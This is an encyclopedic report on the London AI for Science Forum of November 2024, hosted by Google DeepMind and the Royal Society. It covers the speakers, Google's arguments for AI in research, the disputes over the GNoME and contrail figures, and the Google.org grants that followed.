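# The 2024 AI for Science Forum of Google DeepMind and the Royal Society

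## The forum: hosts, timing, speakers and programme

The AI for Science Forum, held in London on 18 November 2024, was a one-day conference about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do for scientific research. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of science, co-hosted it. "AI for science" means using machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from data, for research tasks such as predicting the shape of a molecule or the path of a storm. It is also the name of Google DeepMind's own programme of such work.

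The hosts chose who attended. Google's *The AI for Science Forum* (2024) describes the audience as the scientific community, policymakers and industry leaders. Kundu, who was a guest, wrote in *Deep minds*, an account for the research-technology company Digital Science, that the invited guests came from every part of the research world. A TechCrunch story, which survives in part as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google.org commits $20M to researchers using AI for scientific breakthroughs*, called the event "closed-door".

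### The two hosts

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Google bought it in 2014. On the morning of the forum, Fortune published *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, a commentary by Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chief executive, and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) defined AGI as a machine that matches people at nearly every kind of mental work, and wrote that its promise lay in helping people understand the world. They dated the laboratory's turn to science to 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go and its makers felt their methods were ready for open scientific problems. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the science work, looks for important, hard problems with relevant data and a clear measure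 of progress, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *An inflection point for scientific research* (2025).

The Royal Society is a self-governing fellowship of scientists, engineers and medical researchers whose founding charters date from the 1660s. It supports research, recognises scientific achievement and publishes advice on science policy. It does not sell AI systems, and its work on them has largely examined whether researchers can access them and trust the results.

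Google has been inconsistent about which host took the lead. *9 ways AI is advancing science* (2024), a Google post from the same day, describes the Royal Society as the host "in partnership with Google DeepMind". *Science*, on Google DeepMind's website, describes Google DeepMind as the host in partnership with the Royal Society.

### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

Much of the day drew on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's family of systems for predicting the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds by itself into a three-dimensional shape. The shape reveals a good deal about what the protein does and how a drug might act on it, but finding it in the laboratory is slow. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids in minutes and, according to Hassabis and Manyika, is accurate on average to within the width of an atom. It learned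 mainly from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

Protein structure prediction suited Kohli's criteria unusually well. The problem was fifty years old and clearly important, the archive supplied the data, and CASP already provided a way to measure progress. In this recurring contest, which the biologist John Moult co-founded, research groups predict protein structures and assessors compare the results by a common standard. AlphaFold improved markedly from one contest to the next.

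In one year, Google DeepMind predicted more than 200 million structures, nearly every protein known to science, and released them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. By November 2024, more than two million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold, according to Hassabis and Manyika. They also estimated that the 200 million predictions had saved roughly a billion years of doctoral students' time, assuming about five years for each structure. In its other post that day, Google gave "a year or more" for the laboratory work on one protein, so the saving could be as low as 200 million years. Both estimates are hypothetical, because no one would have done all that work. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind built with Hassabis's drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and drugs. Much less data is available on these interactions,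 as John Jumper, who works on AlphaFold at Google DeepMind, acknowledged at a meeting in June 2024.

On 9 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hassabis and Jumper half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The other half went to David Baker, an American biochemist, for designing new proteins. The forum took place less than six weeks later, and Hassabis and Jumper were to collect their prize in December. Google could therefore open the conference with a result that scientists outside the company had just honoured with a Nobel Prize. This was useful at a time when, according to Axios' article on the event, *AI's scientific path to trust*, public trust in AI was eroding and the industry talked mostly about business efficiency and "superintelligence".

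The company used the forum's date to announce a $20 million fund for researchers, alongside the Fortune commentary and several blog posts. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a policy essay by five Google DeepMind authors issued the same month, listed the Royal Society among the bodies that had lately "recognised the AI for Science opportunity", which the society had done, but with conditions.

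### What the Royal Society had already said

On 28 May 2024 the society published a report under the title *Science in the Age of AI*. Alison Noble, an Oxford professor of biomedical engineering and a vice president of the society, chaired the working group behind it, and more than 100 scientists contributed through interviews, workshops and other activities. The Royal Society's *Science in the age of AI* (2024), the report's page on the society's website, gives four recommendations:

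- Governments, research funders and AI developers should improve access to the infrastructure that AI research needs.
- Funders and developers should give priority to making scientific AI tools accessible and usable.
- Funders and scientific communities should ensure that AI-based research follows the principles of open science, so that others can inspect and reuse it.
- Scientific communities should build the capacity to oversee AI systems in science and ensure their ethical use.

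The Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), its press release for the report, proposed shared regional infrastructure modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states fund jointly. To make AI-based findings more reliable, it suggested agreements that would give researchers access to the data developers use to train their models. It also suggested "red teaming", in which testers try to bypass a system's safeguards.

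The demand for openness applied directly to Google DeepMind, the society's future co-host. Many AI tools are black boxes, meaning that researchers can see the output but not how the tool reached it, and some are proprietary. The Royal Society's *Executive summary* of the report names both features as obstacles to reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat a study and get the same result. Outsiders may lack the code, data or computing power to try. The working group excluded artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind's founding aim, from its scope, so the report took no position on it.

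Two weeks after publication, on 11 and 12 June, the society and the US National Academy of Sciences held a US-UK forum on the same subject at the society's London premises. Four of the roughly thirty speakers were from Google DeepMind: Kohli, Jumper, the weather-forecasting researcher Rémi Lam and Andrew Zisserman, who is also a professor of computer vision at Oxford. Noble presented the society's report alongside one from the US president's science advisers. One session covered open science, reproducibility and privacy, and another covered responsible use. In the session on responsible use, Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, asked policymakers and public funders to help protect research from undue commercial influence. The meeting was not meant to produce recommendations, and the National Academy of Sciences published only a summary of what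 speakers and participants had said.

### The day in order

Some of the same people met again in November, with a different programme. The guests attended a reception at the Royal Society the evening before the forum. Kundu gives the running order for most of the day.

Manyika opened the forum. His prepared text, *A new era of discovery*, surveys what AI had already done in research and in public services such as flood warning. He then spoke with Jennifer Doudna, the Berkeley biochemist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for CRISPR, a method of cutting and changing DNA at a chosen place. They said AI was helping to identify which genetic changes produce a given outcome, and so helping to speed up one-off gene therapies. They also discussed drought-resistant crops and called for lower financial, technical and geographic barriers to the technology's benefits.

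The first panel was called *Science in the Age of AI*, after the society's report, according to Google DeepMind's listing for the session video. Eric Topol, a physician and executive vice president of Scripps Research, led it. The other panellists were Noble, Kohli and Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at the drug company Novartis. Topol called the pace of new work in biology "just dizzying", while Noble urged more care and said that scientists need training to understand the errors AI makes. The panel also discussed how data scientists, whom colleagues in laboratories had often treated as a service and left off the list of authors, were increasingly running the research.

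Siddhartha Mukherjee, a cancer physician and writer at Columbia University, led a second panel on medicine and biology. Kundu leaves this panel out, so its place in the running order is uncertain. The speakers in Google DeepMind's *A View from the Frontier* were Anna Greka of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts; Anne Vincent-Salomon, who heads diagnostic medicine at the Institut Curie, a cancer centre in Paris; and Janet Thornton, a former director of the European Bioinformatics Institute. At the forum, Mukherjee also forecast a serious AI accident, the Guardian reported.

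Thomas Friedman, the New York Times columnist, gave a talk on "climate weirding". He argued that leaps in AI, a disordered climate and political instability were happening at the same time. He said AI might help with carbon emissions, farming and the cost of health care, but only if ethics and politics kept up with it.

Paul Hofheinz, president of the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, led the next session, on infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *Building the Infrastructure for Success* lists three speakers: Asmeret Asefaw Berhe, a soil scientist at the University of California, Merced; Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for communications, innovation and the digital economy; and Fabian Theis, a computational biologist in Munich. Berhe and Hofheinz called for equity, so that AI would not widen the gap between well-equipped and poorly equipped researchers. Tijani described programmes to train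 technical talent in Africa. Kundu's account does not include Theis's remarks.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired the last of the four panels, *Collaborating for Impact*. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wanted government to be more ambitious in using AI and predictive models. Ilan Gur, who ran the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, talked about places where scientists from different fields run into each other. Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate, director of the Francis Crick Institute in London and a former president of the Royal Society, also argued for mixing disciplines. All three thought trust required public engagement.

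The mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry interviewed Hassabis, and the laureates took questions from the audience. Google DeepMind's *AI for Science with Sir Paul Nurse, Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna* (2024), a podcast episode with material from both sessions, covers plastic-eating enzymes, quantum computing and the nuclear pore complex, the large protein gateway into a cell's nucleus. Hassabis said at the forum that the scientific method was "maybe the greatest idea humans have ever had" and that researchers should use it to study AI systems. In the closing session, Nurse asked for deliberate public dialogue about AI before fears and misconceptions became entrenched. Kundu writes that Hassabis was also on stage for that discussion, but the podcast's description lists only Nurse, Doudna and Jumper as answering questions.

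Google staff led two of the sessions, Manyika's conversation with Doudna and Ibrahim's panel. Topol, Mukherjee and Hofheinz, who led the other three panels, came from outside Google. Fry is harder to classify because she is an independent academic who also presents Google DeepMind's podcast. Of the 22 people in these sessions, five worked for Google and only Noble was billed in the programme as an officer of the Royal Society.

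Some guests from outside the company had institutional ties to it. Thornton's former institute hosts the AlphaFold database with Google DeepMind. According to Johnson (2024), in *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science*, the Institut Curie coordinates a women's cancer institute that Google's philanthropic arm had already funded. Neither tie is unusual in a field where Google funds and collaborates so widely, but both affect how far the guests could act as a check on the host.

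### The surviving record

Most public information about the forum comes from Google. The company collected five articles on its blog, and Google DeepMind put the sessions on YouTube and released the 54-minute podcast episode three days later. The blog has the text of Manyika's address "as prepared for delivery", which may differ from what the audience heard. The videos drew few viewers for a channel with 663,000 subscribers. In one undated count, Topol's panel had 8,770 views and Ibrahim's had 1,656.

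Independent coverage is more limited. The Guardian and Axios reported from the event, and TechCrunch covered the fund. Kundu wrote the only detailed account by a guest. He writes warmly about the hosts, thanks them at the end, and records almost no disagreement between speakers.

These sources place the event in London but do not name the building used for the day itself. They also do not include an attendance figure or details of who paid and how the hosts split the cost.

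Google called the forum "inaugural", which implied a series, but no public trace of a second one had appeared by early December 2026. A year after the event, Google DeepMind's science page still mentioned only the 2024 meeting. Later gatherings at the Royal Society had other organisers. AIhub's *AI for science* (2026) describes a day-long conference that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran there on 31 March 2026 under the similar name "AI for Science". Hassabis, Noble and Nurse appeared together again at the society on 26 May 2026, in a public discussion in the Nobel Prize Dialogue series. According to the Nobel Prize's *The Future of Science With AI* (2026), that evening's talk began with Noble discussing the findings of the society's 2024 report.

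## Google's case for AI as a scientific tool

Google made its case in two texts, Manyika's opening address and the policy essay *A new golden age of discovery*. The essay is for science policymakers and funders. It is dated only "November 2024" and does not mention the forum, so it is unclear whether Google launched it there. Conor Griffin, the first of its five authors, gave evidence to a parliamentary group a week before the forum.

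### From a slowdown in science to a call for public money

The argument starts from a slowdown in scientific progress. The scientific workforce grew more than sevenfold over half a century in the United States alone, but Griffin and his colleagues write that each breakthrough takes more and more researchers and that society has not benefited as much as might be expected. They point to weak productivity growth and stalled progress on the United Nations' development goals for 2030. This is the weakest step in the argument, because low investment or bad policy could hold back both even if research were going well.

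Google argues that scale and complexity are making scientific progress harder. Researchers must absorb a growing literature before they can add to it, and many experiments have become slow and expensive. Working out one protein's structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000. Some problems also have too many possible answers for anyone to search by hand. A protein 400 amino acids long could have any of 20⁴⁰⁰ sequences, and a drug designer has more than 10⁶⁰ possible small molecules to choose from.

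Machine learning can find patterns in large datasets and search such spaces quickly, so the authors conclude that it suits these problems, without claiming that it suits every problem. Kohli's criteria include the availability of relevant data, and few fields have an archive comparable to the one used to train AlphaFold. The authors acknowledge that scientists have little data on much of nature and society, including soils and the informal economy.

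Manyika described AI as part of a long history of computational aids to science. He cited Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who used calculation to describe how impulses travel along a nerve and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1963. He said that AI was a tool to assist scientists and that the excitement about it did not come from a belief that it could replace them. He wanted developers to fix AI's current shortcomings, scientists to follow the scientific method and manage the risks, and more people in more places to have access to AI.

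Griffin and his colleagues expected scientists to keep their jobs, arguing that AI is most useful for tasks people do badly and that cheaper science will raise the demand for scientists. They concluded that governments should make AI for science a top priority and that no country yet had a comprehensive strategy. They admitted that they were writing from the viewpoint of a private laboratory. Google sells AI models and computing power, so it could expect to gain from some of the spending they wanted.

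### Opportunities, risks and proposals

*A new golden age of discovery* lists five places where AI could remove a bottleneck:

- **Knowledge.** Language models could help scientists digest the literature. Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to pull specific data out of the relevant part of a set of 200,000 papers within a day.
- **Data.** AI could clean up measurements and label them. At least a third of microbial proteins have no reliable description of what they do.
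- **Experiments.** Simulation could make scarce laboratory time go further. With a Swiss university, the company trained AI to control the shape of the hot plasma in a simulated fusion reactor.
- **Models.** AI could capture systems with many interacting parts, such as the weather. The company's 2023 system forecast up to ten days ahead and beat traditional models on accuracy and speed.
- **Solutions.** AI could search huge sets of candidate molecules, proofs or algorithms for the few worth pursuing.

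The paper lists nine ingredients for success: a well-chosen problem, sound evaluation, computing power, data, the right organisation, work across disciplines, adoption by users, partnerships, and attention to safety and responsibility.

They then discuss five risks that scientists often raise, to creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment. They argue that AI can be a net benefit in all five areas, though they are least confident about creativity and equity. For each area, they describe science's existing failings and weigh the damage AI might do against the improvement it might bring. Language models invent citations, for example, but the *Science* journals have tested an AI tool that checks images. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining why the protein folds that way, but its predicted structures helped one group find an ancient relative of a protein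 family useful for editing RNA. On energy use, they expect AI's applications to matter more than its direct emissions.

These arguments are about what could happen. In their last policy proposal, the authors ask researchers to find out how far AI is "actually benefiting or harming" creativity, reliability and the environment, so they did not yet have that evidence.

The first of four proposals is a public call for the most important scientific problems that suit AI, backed by a major global fund and modelled on the list of 23 unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. The second is an international network of "data observatories" to survey what data each field has and lacks. The company's analysis found that fewer than 7% of papers in key environmental fields used AI. The third is for governments to aim to give every postgraduate science student access to an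 introductory course on AI, much as students now learn basic statistics. The fourth is for governments to fund research on how scientists use AI and to try out new kinds of research institution. None of the proposals includes a cost estimate.

### Three headline figures

In his address, Manyika repeated the figure of 2 million researchers for AlphaFold. *A new golden age of discovery* describes them as 2 million "users" of the AlphaFold database. The database is free, so some of them are probably students or curious members of the public. The figure may also miss scientists who run the software themselves or use tools that others have built on it. It is good evidence of very wide use, but it is not a count of working scientists. The essay adds that these users had viewed over 7 million structures, about 3.5% of the 200 million available. The share in use may be higher, since some people download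 structures in bulk, but the low percentage is another reason to doubt that the predictions saved a billion years of work.

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a Google DeepMind system that predicts new inorganic crystals, a class of solids that includes silicon and many battery materials. According to the essay, GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals, of which simulations suggest that 380,000 are stable at low temperatures. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) had announced both numbers a year before the forum, in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. Kundu, describing the forum's first panel, instead wrote of "2.2 million new stable inorganic crystals".

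The gap comes from how chemists define stability. A compound is stable if it cannot reach a lower energy by breaking up into other compounds. The lowest-energy compounds for a given set of elements form a boundary called the convex hull, and a new candidate counts as stable if it lies on or below that boundary. All 2.2 million lay below the hull from before GNoME, but adding them all lowers the hull and leaves most of them above it. In conference slides the month before the forum, Aykol (2024), a Google DeepMind scientist, listed 2.2 million as stable against the earlier database and just over 400,000 as newly stable. Experimenters had made 736. Kundu's figure therefore holds only against the earlier hull, which GNoME's results had replaced.

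Chemists had also questioned whether the materials in the smaller count were new. Seven months before the forum, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Both work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Anthony Cheetham is a former treasurer and vice-president of the Royal Society. They looked through the first 250 entries in one public GNoME database and drew ten at random from the 384,870 in another. All ten had a recognisable counterpart in the standard database of known crystals.

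Cheetham and Seshadri's main complaint was that GNoME predicted ordered structures for compounds that would really be disordered. Its energy calculations assume a temperature near absolute zero and give every atom a fixed place. One predicted compound, for example, has terbium and samarium, two metals with very similar chemistry, in separate positions. At the temperatures chemists use to make such compounds, the two would almost certainly mix at random, forming a blend with a structure already known from another compound. The larger database also had more than 18,000 entries containing radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the approach was sound and expected the list to include some new compounds. They wanted the filtering to use chemical knowledge, and they would call the entries "proposed compounds" until someone showed a use for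 them.

Google DeepMind told the technology site The Register that it stood by all its claims, Silicon Republic reported. Later evidence has mostly favoured the critics. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) describes tests in which researchers swapped similar elements around in 23 GNoME entries. In 18 of them, the swap changed the energy so little that the arrangements were interchangeable even below room temperature. This was true of none of the ten real crystals tested for comparison. The 23 entries had already failed a plausibility check, so the result cannot show how common the problem is across the whole database.

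Swaps of this kind may also explain why GNoME's output looks so original. According to *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026), only 3.6% of 5,000 public entries use the same set of elements as any crystal in the standard database since 1980, but 76.8% have a familiar ratio of atoms, so most entries put new combinations of elements into old templates.

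The most direct way to check predicted compounds is to try to make them. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, attempted 34 from three similar databases, though not from GNoME. Most did not form in the predicted structure, and ten came out as disordered versions of it. Four formed previously unreported ordered structures. The team used only one method, melting the ingredients together in an electric arc, and another might have worked better. They also describe an earlier group that succeeded with 15 of 16 predictions by staying within one well-understood chemical family, which supports Cheetham and Seshadri's call to use more chemical knowledge when filtering predictions.

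Chemical & Engineering News reported that by December 2025 critics were calling for the retraction of the GNoME paper, arguing that many of its supposedly novel crystals were duplicates. According to a feature from IUCr, the International Union of Crystallography, the magazine's article also covered near-duplicates in databases of crystals that people had made and measured. Duplication therefore also occurs without AI, but it matters more for a claim to have found hundreds of thousands of new crystals.

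Manyika said that Google had used AI to predict where contrails would form, tested the forecasts on 70 American Airlines flights and found "a 54% reduction in emissions". Contrails are the white trails behind aircraft, and they warm the climate by trapping heat. Manyika mislabelled the figure. Google's own report of the test, *How AI is helping airlines mitigate the climate impact of contrails* (Elkin and Sanekommu, 2023), gives 54% as the reduction in contrails, which the company measured from satellite images. The airline's announcement, *American Airlines Participates in First-Of-Its-Kind Research on Contrail Avoidance* (AviationPros), specifies that the reduction was measured by distance. Flights that tried to avoid contrails burned 2% more fuel, so their carbon dioxide emissions went up. Elkin and Sanekommu put the extra fuel as low as 0.3% across a whole airline, because only a few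 flights would need to change course.

Google's randomised trial in *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* found 63.6% fewer contrails on flights whose pilots had the predictions. A much larger trial, *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026), put the forecasts into an airline's ordinary flight planning. Contrail formation fell by 62% on the 112 flights that flew the avoidance plan, with no significant difference in fuel use. Across all 1,232 eligible flights, it fell by 11.6%. The 11.6% figure is the better guide to what an airline would get today, because it includes the flights that never followed the plan.

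### Who gets the credit

In an interview with Axios, not on stage at the forum, Denis Newman-Griffis of the Centre for Machine Intelligence at Sheffield University objected to the way people describe such results. Newman-Griffis said a statement like "AI discovered new protein structures" leaves out the people who designed the algorithms, chose the data and interpreted the output. It also makes AI seem "nebulous, difficult to control, impossible to understand", which does not earn trust.

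In his address, Manyika mostly credited people rather than AI. He said that "my colleagues were able to predict" protein structures, and he named the academic partners who helped map part of the human brain. Google's publicity has been less careful. Its 2023 announcement of GNoME has the line "AI tool GNoME finds 2.2 million new crystals". But Manyika also told Axios he worried that people might not recognise useful systems, such as flood forecasts, as AI. Google therefore has a reason to mention AI in its headlines if it wants those systems to improve AI's reputation.

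Hassabis cautioned that AI was "not a magic bullet", but he hoped it would cut the time needed to design a drug to months or weeks. In 2026 he was still chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. Once researchers have designed a drug, they must test it in cells, animals and patients. Griffin and his colleagues named disease monitoring as one of the tasks that would be harder to speed up with AI.

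### From instruments to agents

In early 2026 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences devoted an issue of its journal *Daedalus* to AI and science. Manyika (2026) wrote the introduction, *Introductory Notes*. Kohli, who wrote the 2024 essay with four others, contributed *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). He still called AI "our newest instrument" but now also wrote of "machine intuition".

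The larger change came in July, when Google DeepMind published *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers. It is about AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that can plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using databases and other software. In 2024 Griffin and his colleagues thought that AI assistants made a "relatively small contribution" to a narrow range of tasks, but less than two years later the company was crediting agents with producing good hypotheses.

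Google's leading example is the work of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team spent most of a decade working out that some drug-resistant bacteria spread resistance by acquiring tails from viruses, which let them move between host species. Before the team published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Two days later it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the experiments. In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Neither of his two choices helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's three did. The company chose both examples, and the liver trial was very small, with only five drugs.

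Mathematics has changed more since 2024. The 2024 paper said that AI systems "still struggle with the deeper creativity and reasoning" that human scientists rely on, and its best evidence of progress was four correct answers out of six in a contest for school pupils. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result. The 2024 judgement is now out of date, at least in mathematics. Mathematics has an advantage over most sciences because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

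Elsewhere someone still has to do the experiment, and Google DeepMind now treats this as the main obstacle. Agents make it easy to generate ideas, but testing them is still slow and expensive. In 2023, GNoME had already produced far more candidates than chemists could hope to make. The company therefore wants governments to give all scientists access to agents, prepare public data for agents to use, pay for more laboratory capacity (including automated laboratories) and let peer reviewers use agents too. Of its four proposals from 2024, only the one on data reappears among these four new priorities. The company believes governments are already working on training and new kinds of institution.

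The company is also less reassuring about scientists' jobs than it was in 2024, when it described future demand for science as "practically limitless". The 2026 essay predicts that junior scientists will worry about their institutions spending money on AI instead of staff, and warns that new researchers could lose skills before they have the judgement to use agents well. It suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without agents. Alex Davies, who helps lead the laboratory's mathematics work, said he could imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to ask next.

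## Promises of wider access

Wider access to AI was a theme of the forum. In his opening address, Manyika made it one of three priorities, asking for AI tools and resources to reach "more scientists in more places" and for the benefits to reach people everywhere. Google returned to the theme in 2026, when it asked governments to give all scientists access to AI agents.

### Tools, resources and benefits

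Speakers at the forum used "access" to mean three things. The first was scientists' ability to use AI tools built by others. The second was access to the computing power, data and training that scientists also need to adapt a tool, build a new one or test its predictions. The third was everyone else's ability to get the results, such as a medicine or a flood warning, at an affordable price.

The free AlphaFold database is Google's best example of access to a tool. Manyika later told Scientific American that AI was "democratizing science" and that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries had used the database, up from two million at the time of the forum. The number of countries doesn't show how evenly use is spread, since a country with one user counts as much as one with 100,000. Still, the claim has some precedent. *A new golden age of discovery* points out that the release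 of more satellite data led to more research from under-represented communities, and predicts that cheap AI servers and databases will have a similar effect.

The infrastructure panel was more concerned with resources. Berhe and Hofheinz worried about a digital divide. Free tools would not prevent one, because a laboratory with its own computers and equipment can do far more with a free prediction than a laboratory without them. Tijani's answer was to train people. Kundu cited his African programmes as proof that talent can be developed anywhere, but did not name them or say how many people they had trained.

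Google accepts much of the panel's argument in its policy papers. *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* asks governments to address the "uneven global distribution" of data and computing power. Griffin and his colleagues add that universities often lack the engineers to keep large computing systems running, and that some good data goes unused. For example, biodiversity records are held under restrictive licences, and publicly funded fusion laboratories have decades of unreleased results.

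Doudna raised the question of who benefits, and put the price of a CRISPR gene therapy at about $2 million a patient. She and Manyika hoped that AI would make such treatments more affordable. AI could reduce the cost of research, but the price also depends on manufacturing, hospital care and what the seller decides to charge, which better access to AI tools would not directly change.

Flood forecasting is a stronger case because Google provides the forecasts for free. Manyika said at the forum that Google's Flood Hub covered 700 million people in more than 100 countries, and he later told Scientific American that it covered over two billion in more than 150. These figures include everyone who lives where a forecast is available, whether or not they received a warning or could act on it.

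### The Google.org fund

The forum produced one concrete commitment on access. Johnson, the head of Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, announced $20 million for academic and non-profit organisations around the world that use AI on problems spanning several sciences. Google.org would add $2 million in Google cloud computing credits and free technical help from Google staff. Johnson listed rare and neglected diseases, experimental biology, materials science and sustainability as promising fields. Google's AI teams and outside experts would identify the recipients.

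The $20 million fund was small by Google's standards. Google.org had given more than $200 million to organisations using AI in science over the previous five years, so the fund equalled roughly six months of its usual giving. eWeek's *Google Unleashes $20 Million Power Play to Revolutionize AI Research in Science* (2024) compared the fund with Amazon's recent pledge of $110 million in grants and credits for AI researchers. Hassabis said he hoped Google's fund would "inspire others to join us in funding this important work".

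Google named the recipients in January 2026, fourteen months after the forum, in Google's *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund*. They were:

- **United States:** UW Medicine in Seattle, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, the Innovative Genomics Institute at Berkeley and the Rockefeller University in New York.
- **United Kingdom:** the Sainsbury Laboratory, the University of Liverpool and UNEP-WCMC, a conservation centre linked to the United Nations Environment Programme.
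- **Elsewhere in Europe:** the Technical University of Munich in Germany, the start-up Spore.Bio in France and the Swiss Plasma Center in Switzerland.
- **Africa:** the Infectious Disease Institute at Makerere University in Uganda.
- **International:** the Periodic Table of Food Initiative, which is mapping thousands of unknown molecules in food.

The average grant was about $1.7 million. The Makerere team is using AlphaFold and other AI tools to predict how malaria parasites evolve, so researchers can spot drug resistance sooner. The Berkeley institute is studying the microbes in cows, looking for interactions that scientists could edit to cut the animals' methane emissions. UNEP-WCMC is using language models to search millions of scientific records and map where all 350,000 known plant species grow.

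Google wrote that every recipient shared its commitment to open science, and that it expected their work to lead to open-source datasets and solutions. This expectation is weaker than a published condition, because the announcement sets no deadline and mentions no penalty for keeping results private. This matters most for Spore.Bio, which is developing a scanner to detect drug-resistant bacteria in under an hour and may have commercial reasons to keep some of its work private. In 2024 Johnson had offered the money only to academic and non-profit organisations, but by 2026 Google's description of the fund included start-ups.

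Several recipients already had links to the forum or to Google DeepMind. Doudna founded the Berkeley institute, Theis from the infrastructure panel is a professor at the Technical University of Munich, and the Swiss Plasma Center belongs to the university that worked with Google DeepMind on fusion. All three are leading institutions that might well have won support from any funder, but when a company's teams help to identify recipients, groups they already know are likely to have an advantage.

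### The 2026 awards

The second round was an open competition, which Google (2026) launched in February with $30 million for work on health, crisis resilience and the environment. WILDLABS, an online community for conservation technology, listed grants of $500,000 to $3 million for non-profits, social enterprises and academic institutions. Johnson (2026) announced the results on 14 October in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*. By then the total had grown to $36 million. The average grant was about $2.1 million, a quarter more than in the first round. Recipients could also get cloud credits and six months of free help from Google staff.

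More than 3,000 applicants from 30 countries entered the grant competition, according to ITWeb's *UCT gets R26m Google grant for AI drug research* (2026). Fewer than one in 170 succeeded. Researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold, which suggests that a free database reaches many more countries than a grant competition does.

The full list in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge* allows a comparison of the two rounds:

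| Where the lead organisation is based | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 8 |
| Europe | 6 | 3 |
| Africa | 1 | 2 |
| Australia, Canada, Chile and Singapore | 0 | 4 |
| International | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **17** |

The African awards in October went to the University of Cape Town and AfriClimate AI, which is counted in the table as African because it works there. AfriClimate AI is using satellite data to look for early signs of deadly storms, to give people in the Sahel and East Africa more warning of flash floods.

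Judged by location alone, the grants are a poor match for "more scientists in more places". Of the 29 awards, 21 went to organisations in the United States or Europe, which already have many of the world's best-equipped laboratories. The second round reached further, with five of its 17 recipients working outside Europe and North America, compared with one of the 12 in the first round. But the share going to the United States also rose, from a third to almost half.

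A project can help people far from the laboratory that runs it, so its location is only a rough guide to who benefits. The Cape Town project, which received $1.6 million, comes closest to offering all three kinds of access. Guidelines on matching medicines to patients' genes draw mostly on data from European and East Asian populations, although Africa has the greatest human genetic diversity. Kelly Chibale's team will catalogue variation in more than 50 genes that affect how the body processes drugs, use AI to predict which variants matter, and test the strongest predictions in the laboratory. It will begin with treatments for tuberculosis, HIV and malaria.

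The team has promised to release its software, models and curated data, and it is designing its tools for doctors with slow internet connections. It will also train African postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers. If the work succeeds, patients could get safer doses of existing medicines without waiting for a new drug.

It is too early to judge results from either round, since the first recipients were announced less than a year ago and the second group less than two months ago. Severson (2026) reports in *In Brief* that one of the October winners, a fusion team at the University of Texas at Austin, will receive its funding over three years.

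In October 2026, Georgia Tech (2026) announced that Google.org had also committed $5 million, with $2.25 million in the first year, to help more scientists across the United States use AI in their research. The commitment is three times the size of the Cape Town award, and the United States already has 12 of the 29 grants.

### AlphaFold 3 as a test of access

Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, the version recognised by the Nobel Prize, and put its predictions in the free database. Other researchers adapted the code for new uses. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the code. A complete database of AlphaFold 3's predictions was impractical, because proteins and other molecules can combine in an enormous number of ways. Google DeepMind instead offered a free website, AlphaFold Server, where scientists could request predictions for non-commercial work.

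The server suited biologists who could not program, but it had tight limits. Each user could make ten predictions a day, a limit later raised to 20. Users also had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test a new drug candidate. *AlphaFold 3 angst*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN, cited Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He said a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could manage with the server, but researchers who develop new methods need to run many predictions.

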